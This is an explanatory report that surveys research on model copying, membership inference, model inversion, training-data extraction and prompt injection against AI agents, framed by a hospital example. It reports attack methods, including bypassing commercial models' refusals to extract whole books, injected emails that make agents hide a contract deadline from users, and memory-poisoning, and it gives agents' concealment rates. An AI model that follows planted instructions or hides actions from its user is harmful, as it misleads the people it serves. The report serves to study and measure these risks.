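In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes a long reasoning trace before its final answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also describes a distillation experiment in which the company used R1 to generate 800,000 examples and trained smaller public models on them, with no further training by trial and error. DeepSeek owned R1, so the distillation was authorised. The paper compares the smaller models on GPQA Diamond (a test of graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry) and AIME 2024 (an American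 mathematics competition for school students). It also includes GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that does not write a reasoning trace, for comparison.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (original, 671 billion parameters) | 71.5% | 79.8% |
| Student, 32 billion | 62.1% | 72.6% |
| Student, 14 billion | 59.1% | 69.7% |
| Student, 7 billion | 49.1% | 55.5% |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 33.8% | 28.9% |
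| GPT-4o | 49.9% | 9.3% |

The 32-billion-parameter student has about a twentieth of R1's parameters and scored within ten points of it on both tests. The smallest student did far worse on the science test, GPQA, where guessing among the four options would score 25 per cent. But the smallest student still solved three times as many competition problems as GPT-4o. Size may not explain all of these differences, because the two smallest students started from models that already specialised in mathematics.

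These scores do not show how much R1 contributed to each student's performance, since the starting models were already capable. For comparison, DeepSeek trained the same 32-billion-parameter starting model without R1's help, using more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training rewards correct answers. It reached 55.0 per cent on the GPQA science test and 47.0 per cent on the AIME mathematics test. The distilled model scored 7 points higher on GPQA and almost 26 points higher on AIME.

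That pattern makes the 2025 result easier to reconcile with the one from 2023. Factual knowledge still seems hard to pass on through answers, but a problem-solving method passes on well if the answers spell out the steps. DeepSeek's experiment was also closer to the narrow copying that had worked before, but used much more data. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distilling R1 requires around 4 billion tokens, more than 25 times what Gudibande and colleagues used. Their reassurance that copying gives a weaker model little beyond style no longer holds.

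Experiments from 2026 support the idea that much of what a student model learns comes from the reasoning trace. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) trained two capable public models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on traces rewritten to be poor teaching material, and both models got worse. When the original model was merely asked to write in dense technical jargon, the student's accuracy stayed within 3 per cent of what it achieved with normal traces. A student that learned only surface style should have been more sensitive to the jargon.

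*Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) likewise treats step-by-step reasoning as the main thing an attacker wants from a model's interface. Researchers still disagree about how to measure success. In most tests, the attacker asks each question once and trains on the answer. Libon and colleagues repeated one such test with a slightly more resourceful attacker and reached the opposite conclusion about whether the copying had been prevented.

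### Using a copy to attack the original

An earlier section described how a copied face-recognition model made it easier to reconstruct the faces of 40 people. Copies can also help an attacker fool the original. Jagielski and colleagues recovered small networks almost exactly, and the adversarial inputs they prepared on the copies had the same effect on the originals every time. Xiao reports that adversarial inputs also transferred almost perfectly from copies that were close but not exact. Zhao and colleagues cite similar work on BERT, an early language model from Google, in which the copy shared the original's weaknesses.

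The contractor therefore needs a faithful copy to try out changes to a chart without being seen. An accurate but unfaithful copy, such as B in the example above, would often mislead the contractor because it differs from the company's model on almost a quarter of patients.

Copying and membership inference can reinforce each other. Xiao used the set of small photographs to test a method that alternates between the two. In each round, the attacker used the current copy to guess which photographs had been in the original's training data, then sent those as the next queries. The answers improved the copy, which then made better guesses. With 16,000 queries and one way of choosing them, fidelity reached 94 per cent, compared with 83 per cent for ordinary copying.

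The guesses about membership also improved. Up to 84.1 per cent of the photographs that the attacker flagged as training data really were, compared with 75.3 per cent for an earlier attack that could send unlimited queries. On a collection of news articles, the figure rose from 65.4 to 71.7 per cent.

However, the set-up favoured the attacker, because a third of the 150,000 photographs available for queries came from the original model's training data. When none did, the combined method raised fidelity only from 76 to 79 per cent. The data broker, who might hold one genuine member among a hundred people, also could not expect 84 per cent of flags to be correct, because of the base-rate problem explained in the previous section.

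Zhao and colleagues also cite an experiment on BERT-based services that extracted both a working copy of the model and personal attributes of the people whose text it was trained on. The same queries can therefore harm both the developer and those people.

### What a copyist must already have

*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that researchers often exaggerate the threat of model extraction. Developers spend money on collecting data, labelling it and training the model. An attacker still has to train a model and usually needs suitable data too, so the only certain saving is on labels, which may be cheap.

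Their experiments measured how much the original contributes to a copy's accuracy. An attacker who held a random tenth of the original's training photographs, without labels, could use the original to label them and train a copy that was 79.2 per cent accurate, compared with 95.5 per cent for the original. With half of the photographs, the copy reached 92.1 per cent. Training on the true labels instead of the original's answers worked just as well and just as fast, even when the original returned a full set of probabilities. Also querying the original with unrelated images helped an attacker who had very little real data, but with half of the training set the benefit was at most 1.4 per cent.

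The paper works out what this means in money. A labelling service would have charged around $2,400 for all 60,000 photographs in the set. A method that uses no real photographs needs 20 million queries, so it saves money only if each query costs less than about a hundredth of a cent:

$2,400 / 20,000,000 = $0.00012

An attacker with 3,000 real photographs could pay up to 80 cents per label without spending more than $2,400. But this comparison favors the attacker, since even 6,000 photographs produced a clearly inferior model.

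The objection is convincing for pictures of cats and lorries, which anyone can label, but weaker for the hospital's risk score. Each label there records what happened to a patient over thirty days, which online workers cannot supply. Shafran and colleagues themselves say that copying may be the cheapest source of labels for medical data. The model's simple form also helps the rival, who can recover a logistic regression completely from its answers about a few dozen invented patients.

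The objection is weaker still for language models. Shafran and colleagues studied only classifiers, where each answer adds a single label to data the attacker already has. A reasoning model's answer may contain thousands of words of worked solution, and paying experts to write 800,000 such solutions would be expensive. In DeepSeek's comparison, the 32-billion-parameter model also learned more from R1's answers than from its own trial and error, whereas the copy of a classifier learned no more from the classifier's answers than from the true labels.

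Someone copying a model still needs a strong starting model and enough computing power to train it. DeepSeek's smallest student started from a weaker model and performed worse than the larger ones. But strong starting models are freely available, and DeepSeek used public ones from Alibaba and Meta. Computing power is harder to obtain. Epoch AI argues that a laboratory that wants broad reasoning ability will probably still have to run its own large-scale reinforcement learning, even if it distils a competitor's model.

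### Why a good copy need not mean a lost sale

In most of these experiments, researchers copied their own models, public models or models whose owners had agreed. Gudibande and colleagues imitated a commercial product, ChatGPT, but they compared answers and test scores and did not measure whether OpenAI lost customers. The copied models were often small. *DistillGuard* (2026) uses a public model with 14 billion parameters to represent a commercial product, *Antidistillation is Cheap* uses one with 12 billion, and Libon and colleagues use one with 7 billion. Successfully copying such a model does not show how much a student model could learn from a far larger one.

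DeepSeek also had R1's complete reasoning, which most outsiders lack. Libon and colleagues note that OpenAI shows customers only summaries of its o-series models' reasoning and that Anthropic does the same for Claude 4. A covert copyist working from summaries may get a weaker student model than DeepSeek did. The copyist also has to avoid detection, a problem that laboratory experiments usually leave out. The section on observed campaigns covers it.

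Test scores are an unreliable guide to what customers will buy. Epoch AI warns that distilled models may do well on the tests their makers had in mind and worse elsewhere, especially on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge. A company that chose the 32-billion-parameter student for its mathematics could find it worse at chemistry. For other buyers, a ten-point gap in test scores may not matter. Epoch AI reports that people preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini, which it treats as a distilled model, in only about 56 per cent of direct comparisons.

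Sales could fall by more than the copy's quality would justify. The raters in 2023 accepted wrong answers that sounded right, and a hospital comparing two risk scores in a short trial could make the same mistake. If it chose the cheaper copy, the original developer would lose the contract to a worse product, and the extra errors would harm patients. But the hospital might equally have stayed with the original because it trusted the company, or bought nothing at the original's price. Measuring fidelity and accuracy does not show which outcome applies, because that depends on what the hospital would have done without the copy.

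## Experiments on recovering personal data from a model

### Running a dosing formula backwards

Model inversion attacks use a model to infer personal information, and the first experiments on them concerned medicine. Patients need different doses of the blood thinner warfarin, partly because of their genes. Researchers have built formulas that predict the dose from demographic details, medical history and genetic markers. Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in pharmacogenetics*, showed that someone with such a formula can run it backwards to predict a patient's genetic markers.

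Suppose a gene has three variants. For a man of a certain age and medical history, an invented formula predicts a weekly dose of 38, 30 or 21 milligrams, depending on his variant. The attacker knows that the man takes 22. For each variant, they measure how well the predicted dose fits the real one, assuming that the formula's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 milligrams. They then multiply the fit by the variant's share of the population.

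| Variant | Share of population | Predicted dose | Fit | Share × fit | Probability for this man |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 38 mg | 0.14 | 0.07 | 17% |
| B | 40% | 30 mg | 0.61 | 0.24 | 59% |
| C | 10% | 21 mg | 0.99 | 0.10 | 24% |

The formula changes the attacker's best guess from A, which had a 50 per cent chance of being right, to B, which has a 59 per cent chance. The calculation also works for a man who refused to take part in the study, because it relies on a relationship between genes and dose that holds for patients in general. In the real experiment, the attack predicted a genetic marker about as accurately as a linear model trained to predict it directly from the original records.

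### Group inference and individual disclosure

The warfarin attack is mainly **group inference**, which means learning about a person from a pattern that holds for people like them. Membership inference aims at **individual disclosure**, which means learning something that a model reveals only because a particular person's record was in its training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016) tested it on models built with commercial services, including Google's. The attackers trained a second model to recognise how the target model's predictions differ between records it was trained on and records it wasn't.

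Inversion can also disclose individual records. In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (2015), Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart attacked decision trees, which sort people by a series of simple questions. BigML users had published the trees, which were built from two American surveys. One survey asked whether respondents had ever cheated on a partner, and the other asked whether they had watched a pornographic film in the past year. Each published tree listed how many respondents had followed each branch. An attacker who already knew most of a respondent's other answers could use these counts to infer the sensitive answer.

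The attack never wrongly labelled a respondent as a "yes", but it missed most of the people who had answered "yes". It found 21.1 per cent of those who had admitted to cheating (about 12 of 57) and, in the larger survey, 0.7 per cent of those who had watched a pornographic film (about 20 of roughly 2,900). Without the counts, about 15 per cent of the attacker's "yes" labels were wrong in the first survey and about 60 per cent in the second. The researchers also trained trees on half of the respondents, and the attack was much less precise for the other half. The trees therefore revealed facts about the people they were trained on, beyond any general link between traits such as age and infidelity.

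If a model discloses a woman's own record, the company can delete the record and retrain the model. That does not protect her from group inference, which works even on people the company has no record of. To prevent such inference, she would have to keep private the other facts it relies on, such as her dose. No one can withdraw the link between genes and dose, because doctors need it to prescribe safely.

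The two cases also differ in certainty. The attacker was right about all 12 people who had cheated, while there is a 41 per cent chance that the man on warfarin does not have variant B. An insurer that raises his premium because of that guess harms him whether or not the guess is correct.

Language models have made group inference easier because they can guess a stranger's age, location or occupation from clues in their writing, even if nothing by that person was in the training data. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, tested this on 525 invented conversations and found that larger models in the same family generally guessed better. Removing personal details from the training data would do little to prevent such guesses.

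### Reconstructing faces

In face recognition, each class is one person, so inferring information about a class can also disclose information about an individual. Fredrikson and colleagues trained three face-recognition models on photographs of 40 people. Their attacker reconstructed a face using only the person's name and access to the model. Paid workers then tried to pick the person out of a line-up. For the simplest model, they succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on average, and the most skilled workers reached nearly 95 per cent. The two more complex models produced worse reconstructions, but workers still did far better than chance.

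These portraits were blurred and grey. According to *The Secret Revealer* (2020), earlier attempts to invert neural networks had not produced convincing results. The paper's attack used an image generator that had learned what faces look like from other photographs, and most later attacks do the same. This makes the results more realistic but harder to judge, because a failed reconstruction, which in 2015 looked like a smudge, can now look like a clear photograph of somebody else.

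### Do the standard tests overstate or understate leakage?

Researchers usually score these attacks with a second classifier, which they train on the same private photographs as the target model. If this classifier identifies the right person, the reconstruction counts as a success. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) argues that many such successes are false. The attack adjusts an image until the target model gives a high probability that the image shows a certain person. The image may end up with obscure statistical features of that person's photographs while looking like someone else, which makes it a kind of adversarial input. The second classifier learned the same task from the same photographs, so it often makes the same mistake.

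Ho and colleagues instead had Gemini 2.0, Google's general-purpose model, compare each reconstruction with four real photographs of the target. On genuine photographs, Gemini correctly matched pictures of the same person 94 per cent of the time and wrongly matched pictures of different people 4 per cent of the time. The researchers re-scored 27 combinations of attack, model and data set. Several had scored above 90 per cent on the standard test, but none reached 80 per cent on the new one. One score fell from 91 to 28 per cent. A control experiment supported their explanation. The standard classifier accepted 89 per cent of one attack's failed reconstructions. The researchers then gave it ordinary photographs of strangers, each randomly assigned a name, and it matched fewer than 1 per cent to the assigned name.

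Gemini also makes mistakes, so four people judged each of 300 reconstructions, and the researchers kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Of the images that people said did not show the target, the standard test accepted 43.7 per cent and Gemini accepted 15.1 per cent. The standard test is therefore unreliable, but perhaps less so than when it is measured against Gemini's verdicts, by which it accepts more than 70 per cent of failures in most of the combinations.

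Researchers tend to test every defence against model inversion with the same attack at its published settings. A low score could mean that the defence has removed the private information or only that it has disrupted that attack's search. To find out which, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, made two simple changes to the search and kept the target models the same. On FaceScrub, a collection of photographs of public figures, the attack's success rate rose by a factor of between 1.16 and 6.59 for every model except one, which its designers had built as a research tool and not as a practical defence.

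Both studies tested an undefended model and the same two defences on FaceScrub, using slightly different networks. One defence, transfer learning, trains only the later layers of a network on the private photographs. The other, negative label smoothing, changes the labels the model learns from.

| Model | Ho: standard test | Ho: Gemini's verdict | Smith: usual attack, standard test | Smith: stronger attack, standard test |
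|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 85% | 29% | 82% | 97% |
| Transfer learning | 34% | 25% | 15% | 46% |
| Negative label smoothing | 17% | 11% | 11% | 69% |

Both studies can be right, because they found different errors. Ho and colleagues rescored the same attacks and found that many apparent successes were not likenesses. Smith and colleagues mainly changed the attack, and showed that it had been too weak in many of the apparent failures. The studies agree that transfer learning is a weaker defence than it had seemed. It cuts leakage by 60 per cent on the standard test, but by only an eighth when Gemini does the scoring. Smith and colleagues' stronger attack also shows the defence to be much less effective than earlier results had suggested.

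The factors of 1.16 to 6.59 are less certain than the general conclusion. They come from the same kind of scoring that Ho and colleagues found easy to fool, and a stronger search may also produce more images that fool it. Smith and colleagues partly addressed this by rescoring the usual attack's images with a different classifier, which had been trained to resist adversarial inputs. Changing the classifier alone nearly halved the measured success rate for the undefended model, from 82 to 46 per cent, and more than doubled it for a target model that had itself been through such training, from 43 to 90 per cent.

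Another measurement suggests that the stronger attack did produce better likenesses. A separate face-recognition network measured the distance between the reconstructions and real photographs of the target, and for models trained with negative label smoothing, that distance fell from 1.22 to 0.80. Showing the new images to human judges would test this more directly. For now, it seems likely that undefended models leak fewer recognisable faces than their scores imply, and that several defences protect people less well than their designers reported.

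The attackers in Smith and colleagues' experiments had the model's parameters and a large collection of other faces, which a customer of a commercial service normally lacks. Many commercial systems also work differently, converting each enrolled user's face into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and comparing new photographs with it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DiffMI*, rebuilt faces from embeddings alone and succeeded 84 to 93 per cent of the time against systems designed to resist such reconstruction. Their attacker must first obtain the embedding, for instance through a break-in. The victims are the system's users, who cannot change their faces as they would a stolen password. Retraining the model would not protect them either, because their photographs need not have been in the training data.

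### Telling leaked addresses from invented ones

A language model can reproduce an email address from its training data, but it can also make one up. To distinguish these cases, Makhlouf and colleagues studied seven models trained on the Pile, a large public text collection that includes emails from the energy company Enron. The models had between 70 million and 6 billion parameters. The researchers listed 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers that appeared in both the original Enron emails and the Pile, and counted an output as a leak only if it was on this list.

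Most of the apparent leaks were invented. In 5,000 answers, a model with 1.3 billion parameters produced an average of 1,632 different strings that looked like email addresses, of which 27 were in the training data. It also produced 939 phone numbers, of which 15 were in the training data. An earlier study that used the same model and the same number of prompts had reported 245 addresses without checking them against the training data in this way. An attacker without the researchers' list faces the base-rate problem described earlier, since only about one address in 60 is genuine. The invented phone numbers may also belong to strangers.

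The researchers recovered 1,843 real email addresses (2.1 per cent of those on the list) and 1,091 real phone numbers (4.0 per cent) from 315,000 answers by all seven models. These totals leave out any real details from other parts of the Pile. The models may have inferred some of the addresses rather than memorised them, because a model that has learned how Enron formed its addresses can work one out from an employee's name. The employee's address is exposed either way, but deleting it from the training data would prevent only leaks that depend on memorisation.

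Larger models leaked more real addresses. Four of the models differed only in size. When prompts showed only the layout of an email, the smallest of the four produced one real address in 5,000 answers, while those with 160 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters produced 6, 88 and 263. The proportion of generated addresses that were real also rose, from 0.3 per cent in the smallest model to 4.1 per cent in the largest of the four. In the model with 6 billion parameters, which came from another family, it was 7.5 per cent.

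Repetition had an even clearer effect.

| Times the address appears in the training data | Addresses recovered | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 1,806 | 0.2% |
| 2–3 | 76 of 23,173 | 0.3% |
| 6–13 | 189 of 28,192 | 0.7% |
| 14–49 | 335 of 13,232 | 2.5% |
| 50 or more | 1,191 of 4,422 | 26.9% |

An address that appeared once had about a one in 600 chance of leaking, compared with more than one in four for an address that appeared at least 50 times. The chance for phone numbers similarly rose from 1.4 to 26.3 per cent. People whose signature included their address in every message were therefore much more exposed than people who wrote rarely.

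### What attackers gain from text they already have

Makhlouf and colleagues' attacker could recover many email addresses without knowing anything about the people in the emails. With the 6-billion-parameter model, prompts that showed only the layout of an email recovered 374 real addresses per 5,000 answers, compared with 413 for prompts that used the opening words of real training emails. Knowing the real text mattered more for phone numbers, where it raised the total from 76 to 180. This attacker collects whatever the model produces, but someone looking for a particular person's number needs a way to direct the model to it, usually the text around that number.

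Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, gave a 1.3-billion-parameter model the first half of each of 1,000 passages from its training data. With the best method, the model completed 50.7 per cent of them exactly, even though each passage appeared only once in the training data. The passages came from a benchmark for an extraction contest, so the rate may be lower for ordinary text. The researchers also tested whether membership inference could help an attacker pick the true ending from 20 candidates. Most membership inference tests did no better than choosing the ending to which the model assigned the highest probability.

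For multilingual models, the exact wording of a prompt matters more than its language. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) collected English web pages that contained an email address, a phone number or a Twitter handle. They gave seven models the text that came just before each detail, first in English and then in translation. The table shows how many of the 4,695 email addresses and 3,000 phone numbers they recovered from two models of similar size.

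| Detail and language of the prompt | GPT-J, trained mostly on English | Qwen2.5 7B, multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses, English | 726 | 328 |
| Email addresses, French | 121 | 210 |
| Email addresses, German | 109 | 193 |
| Phone numbers, English | 495 | 285 |
| Phone numbers, French | 18 | 54 |
| Phone numbers, German | 5 | 10 |

GPT-J recovered more details in English, but Qwen still leaked a far larger share of its email addresses after translation. The researchers searched the web for a sample of the translated passages and found no copies, so the models had probably not seen them before. A company that tests its model for leaks only in English could therefore miss a way of extracting the same addresses. Rewording the English text cut the number of recovered email addresses and Twitter handles to between a quarter and a third of the original number, so an attacker who remembers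 only roughly what a page said would recover much less than one who has a copy. Rewording reduced leaks from the multilingual models more than translation did, whereas translation reduced email leaks more in the models trained mostly on English.

This limits the practical danger, because someone with a copy of the page can often read the address on it. Redacted documents are an exception. A court may order a company to publish its emails with the personal details blacked out, leaving an attacker with only the surrounding text. Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, studied this case using diffusion language models, which can fill a gap using the text on both sides of it. They further trained two of these models on 10,000 Enron emails, then had them fill in the missing details. One model restored 40.5 per cent of the email addresses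 exactly. Across both models and both types of detail, using the text on both sides of the gap recovered 2.5 to 4.5 times as many details as using only the text before it.

An ordinary language model of similar size recovered 35.9 per cent of the addresses using only the text before each one. It did better than the diffusion model when the attacker also used the text after each address to choose between candidates. If the hospital published redacted referral letters for research, and the company had trained its summariser on the originals, an attacker might be able to recover some of the redacted details.

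### Whole books from commercial models

Companies that sell language models also train them to refuse some requests and may filter their outputs. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could still extract memorised text by trying to recover 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model a short opening and then repeatedly asked it to continue. Two of the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, did not comply until the researchers bypassed their safeguards. The researchers counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost word for word and in the right order.

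These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest matching passage | Cost of the continuation stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The table cannot be used to rank the models by risk, because the researchers used different settings for each and reported the most successful runs. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its low figure does not show how much of the book it had memorised. All four models are older than the ones these companies sell now.

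No model could produce thousands of matching words by chance, so the text must have been stored in the model's parameters. As a check, Ahmed and colleagues tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had finished training, and none could continue it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced more than 94 per cent of four books, but most experiments recovered 10 per cent of a book or less. The researchers had mostly picked books that an earlier study had found to be heavily memorised by another model, so the results probably overstate how much of a typical book could be recovered.

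The harm in this case falls on authors and publishers, and a later section covers how courts treat memorised text. The experiment also matters to people whose data is in a training set, because it shows that refusals and filters do not reliably stop a commercial model from revealing memorised text. It is much weaker evidence of how many private details such a model has memorised, because a famous novel probably appears in the training data many times, in full copies and in quotations, while a patient's phone number may appear only once.

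### How much the experiments exposed

Claims that models leak personal data "at scale" can refer to the number of people affected, the sensitivity of the data or the ease of the attack. The experiments' results differ widely on each of these measures.

| Experiment | What it recovered | What the attacker already had |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys (Fredrikson and colleagues) | Sexual behaviour of about 12 people in one survey and 20 in the other | The published model and most of each person's other answers |
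| Faces (Fredrikson and colleagues) | Portraits from a set of 40 people | Names and access to the model |
| Enron emails (Makhlouf and colleagues) | 1,843 addresses and 1,091 phone numbers | At least the layout of an email |
| Web pages (Nazare and colleagues) | Up to 726 of 4,695 addresses | The exact text before each address |
| Redacted emails (Wang and Asokan) | 40.5% of the addresses tested | The rest of the text around each address |

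The most sensitive facts were about the fewest people, and the attacker who recovered them already knew a lot about those people. The largest set of data consisted of contact details, many of them for work. Collecting them took little computation, since the whole experiment used 45.5 hours of processor time, but it yielded about one real detail per 107 answers. These details would also have been of little use to the data broker, who is interested in one woman. Even if her email address had been on the list, the chance of recovering it was only about 2 per cent.

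All five experiments used data that were already public. The Enron emails have been online for years, so nobody lost any privacy when a model repeated an address from them. Researchers choose public data partly because they need the originals to check their results, and partly because extracting real secrets would harm people. The experiments therefore show that personal data can be recovered from a model, but not how much secret information models now hold. Commercial models are far larger than the ones in the Enron study, which should make them leak more, but their developers can remove duplicates and personal details before training.

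There is little evidence about medical text. Wang and Asokan cite several attempts to extract personal details from BERT, including versions trained on clinical notes, and none of them worked reliably. BERT is much smaller than current models and was not designed to write text, so these failures are only weak evidence that the company's letter summariser would resist similar attempts.

The effect of repetition suggests that the model would be most likely to memorise the details of the sickest patients, who have the most to lose from disclosure. A patient with severe heart failure might have 50 letters in the training data, each with the same name, phone number and diagnosis at the top. Someone with a single referral would appear once, like the addresses that leaked one time in 600.

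## Experiments on manipulated outputs and users' trust

The company's letter summariser can harm the hospital without revealing anyone's data. If somebody plants a letter that changes what the summariser writes, a doctor may read a summary that leaves out an urgent test result. The doctor's trust in the summariser will fall only if the doctor finds out about the omission, so experimenters have to measure reliability and trust separately.

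Research on attacks has mostly measured reliability. In *Position*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial inputs from 2021 to 2025 and found nine that dealt seriously with human factors, including four on trust. The list does not cover the wider literature on how people use automated advice.

### From altered images to hidden instructions

Much of the early work on adversarial inputs used pictures. A standard experiment gives the attacker the parameters of an image-recognition network. For each pixel, the attacker calculates whether raising or lowering its value would increase the network's error, then moves every pixel by the same small amount, ε, in the harmful direction:

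new value = old value + ε × (+1 or −1)

A person sees almost the same picture, but thousands of small shifts add up inside the network, as they did in the invented task with 10,000 weak clues. In *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models*, Radanliev, Santos and Maple ran this attack on MobileNetV2, a network that recognises everyday objects, and confirmed that larger values of ε cause more errors. They warn that a self-driving car might read a stop sign with a few stickers on it as a yield sign. A person watching the road would still see a stop sign and could brake.

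Users of language-model agents have less chance to notice manipulation. An agent is a language model that can act, for instance by opening files, running code or sending email. It reads material that its user may never look at, and the user often sees only its final message. Prompt injection can change both the agent's actions and that message.

### How often prompt injection works

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition with a $40,000 prize pool. The security company Gray Swan AI ran it with British and American government institutes and several AI developers, some of whose models were targets. Each scenario gave an agent an ordinary job and let the participant write one part of the material the agent would read. In one, a user asked for a summary of urgent emails, and the attack succeeded if the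 agent marked a message about a contract deadline as read and left it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it.

The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2 per cent) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attempt succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

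Dziemian and colleagues describe these rates as an upper bound, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers usually have neither advantage. But the rates also include every failed attempt by participants of very mixed skill, and an attacker can reuse an attack that works. The researchers therefore ran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models, including two that had not been in the competition.

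| Model | Success rate in the competition | Success rate of the reused attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.8% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not included | 16% |

The lower figure for Gemini 3 Pro suggests that Google made its newer model more resistant. But some of the difference may be because participants tailored many of the attacks to Gemini 2.5 Pro and none to Gemini 3 Pro.

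The competition also gives a rough idea of how often an attack would escape notice. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, and in roughly half of those its final message also met the concealment criteria. For Claude Opus 4.5, the proportion was about a quarter. However, an automated judge scored the messages, and no users read them. A real user might miss a clue that the judge caught, or suspect a message that it passed.

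Every attempt contained an attack, so these percentages are not error rates for the agent's ordinary work. If one referral letter in 10,000 carried an attack and 5 per cent of attacks worked, one summary in 200,000 would be corrupted. Doctors would see no change in the summariser's general quality, and their trust in it would probably stay the same even if the corrupted summary led to a death.

### Attackers that adapt

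Most of these attacks are fixed texts, which a developer can learn to resist. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model released in September 2026, also includes tests with an automated attacker that had learned from many attempts on earlier Claude models. Gray Swan trained this attacker on the same scenarios it later used for the tests.

| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts | With safeguards against prompt injection |
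|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks from competitions | 0.1% | Not reported |
| Web browsing, attacks developed on an older model | 2.6% | 0% |
| Operating a computer screen, trained attacker | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Coding, trained attacker | 9.3% | 2.1% |
| Coding, stronger trained attacker | 56.9% | 12.8% |

The same model therefore rarely fails on the fixed attacks but fails more than half the time against the strongest attacker. Anthropic's models did much better on the fixed attacks than other developers' models. With up to 15 attempts per scenario, attackers succeeded 1.0 per cent of the time against Fable 5.1, 9.2 per cent against the best competitor, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24 and 53 per cent against most of the other models. The card has no comparable results for competitors against the trained attackers.

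Safeguards cut the strongest attacker's success rate by more than three-quarters, but they protected few scenarios completely. When the attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, it succeeded at least once in 38 without the safeguards and in 36 with them. Anthropic considers this a stress test, since a real attacker would not have trained on the target and would risk detection with each attempt. The card also notes that one email sent to a thousand inboxes can reach a thousand agents, so repeated attempts take little effort.

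Every successful attack counted in the 56.9 per cent was on a request handled by an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A filter against misuse for hacking had redirected about 64 per cent of the requests to that model, so the attacker must have succeeded on roughly nine in ten of those. The attacker failed on all 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, but these may have contained milder attacks, since the filter did not redirect them.

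Repeated attempts to fool a model matter more in some settings than in others. The trade publication VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test. When it operated a computer screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the chance of at least one success rose to 78.6 per cent over 200 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 17.8 per cent chance of success, that figure would have reached 86 per cent after only ten. The model must have been easy to fool in some situations and very hard to fool in others, so an average is a poor guide to a particular user's risk.

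Developers also choose which results to emphasise. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research organisation Simula, argues that an earlier card disclosed weaker resistance to prompt injection, but inconspicuously, under a reassuring headline. The Fable 5.1 card's opening summary mentions the fixed-attack benchmark, on which the model set a company record, but not the 56.9 per cent figure, which appears in the detailed results.

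The measurements may miss slower attacks. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark that tests attacks that build up over several sessions. For example, a document that an agent reads today could plant a false entry in its long-term memory and distort an unrelated task weeks later. In one experiment that Chu cites, attempts to plant such entries succeeded 98.2 per cent of the time. A user who noticed the later error would have little chance of tracing it to the document.

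### Relying on bad outputs and rejecting good ones

Users who trust a model too much follow outputs they should have rejected (**over-reliance**), and users who trust it too little reject outputs they should have followed (**under-reliance**). Suppose the hospital receives 1,000 risk scores. The billing contractor has corrupted 50 of them, and the other 950 are right. Without the score, doctors judge 80 per cent of patients correctly, including those with corrupted charts.

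| | Follow every score | Ignore every score | Reject suspicious scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted scores followed | 50 | 0 | 20 |
| Sound scores rejected | 0 | 950 | 95 |
| Wrong decisions | 50 | 200 | 45 |

Doctors who never hear of the attack make 50 wrong decisions. If they hear of it and abandon the score, they make 200. In the last column, doctors who receive a warning reject 30 of the corrupted scores along with 95 sound ones. They misjudge a fifth of those 125 patients, which makes 25 errors, and follow the remaining 20 corrupted scores, which brings the total to 45. The warning prevents only five errors because sound scores are so much more common than corrupted ones that doctors reject more of them, even though they reject most of the corrupted scores.

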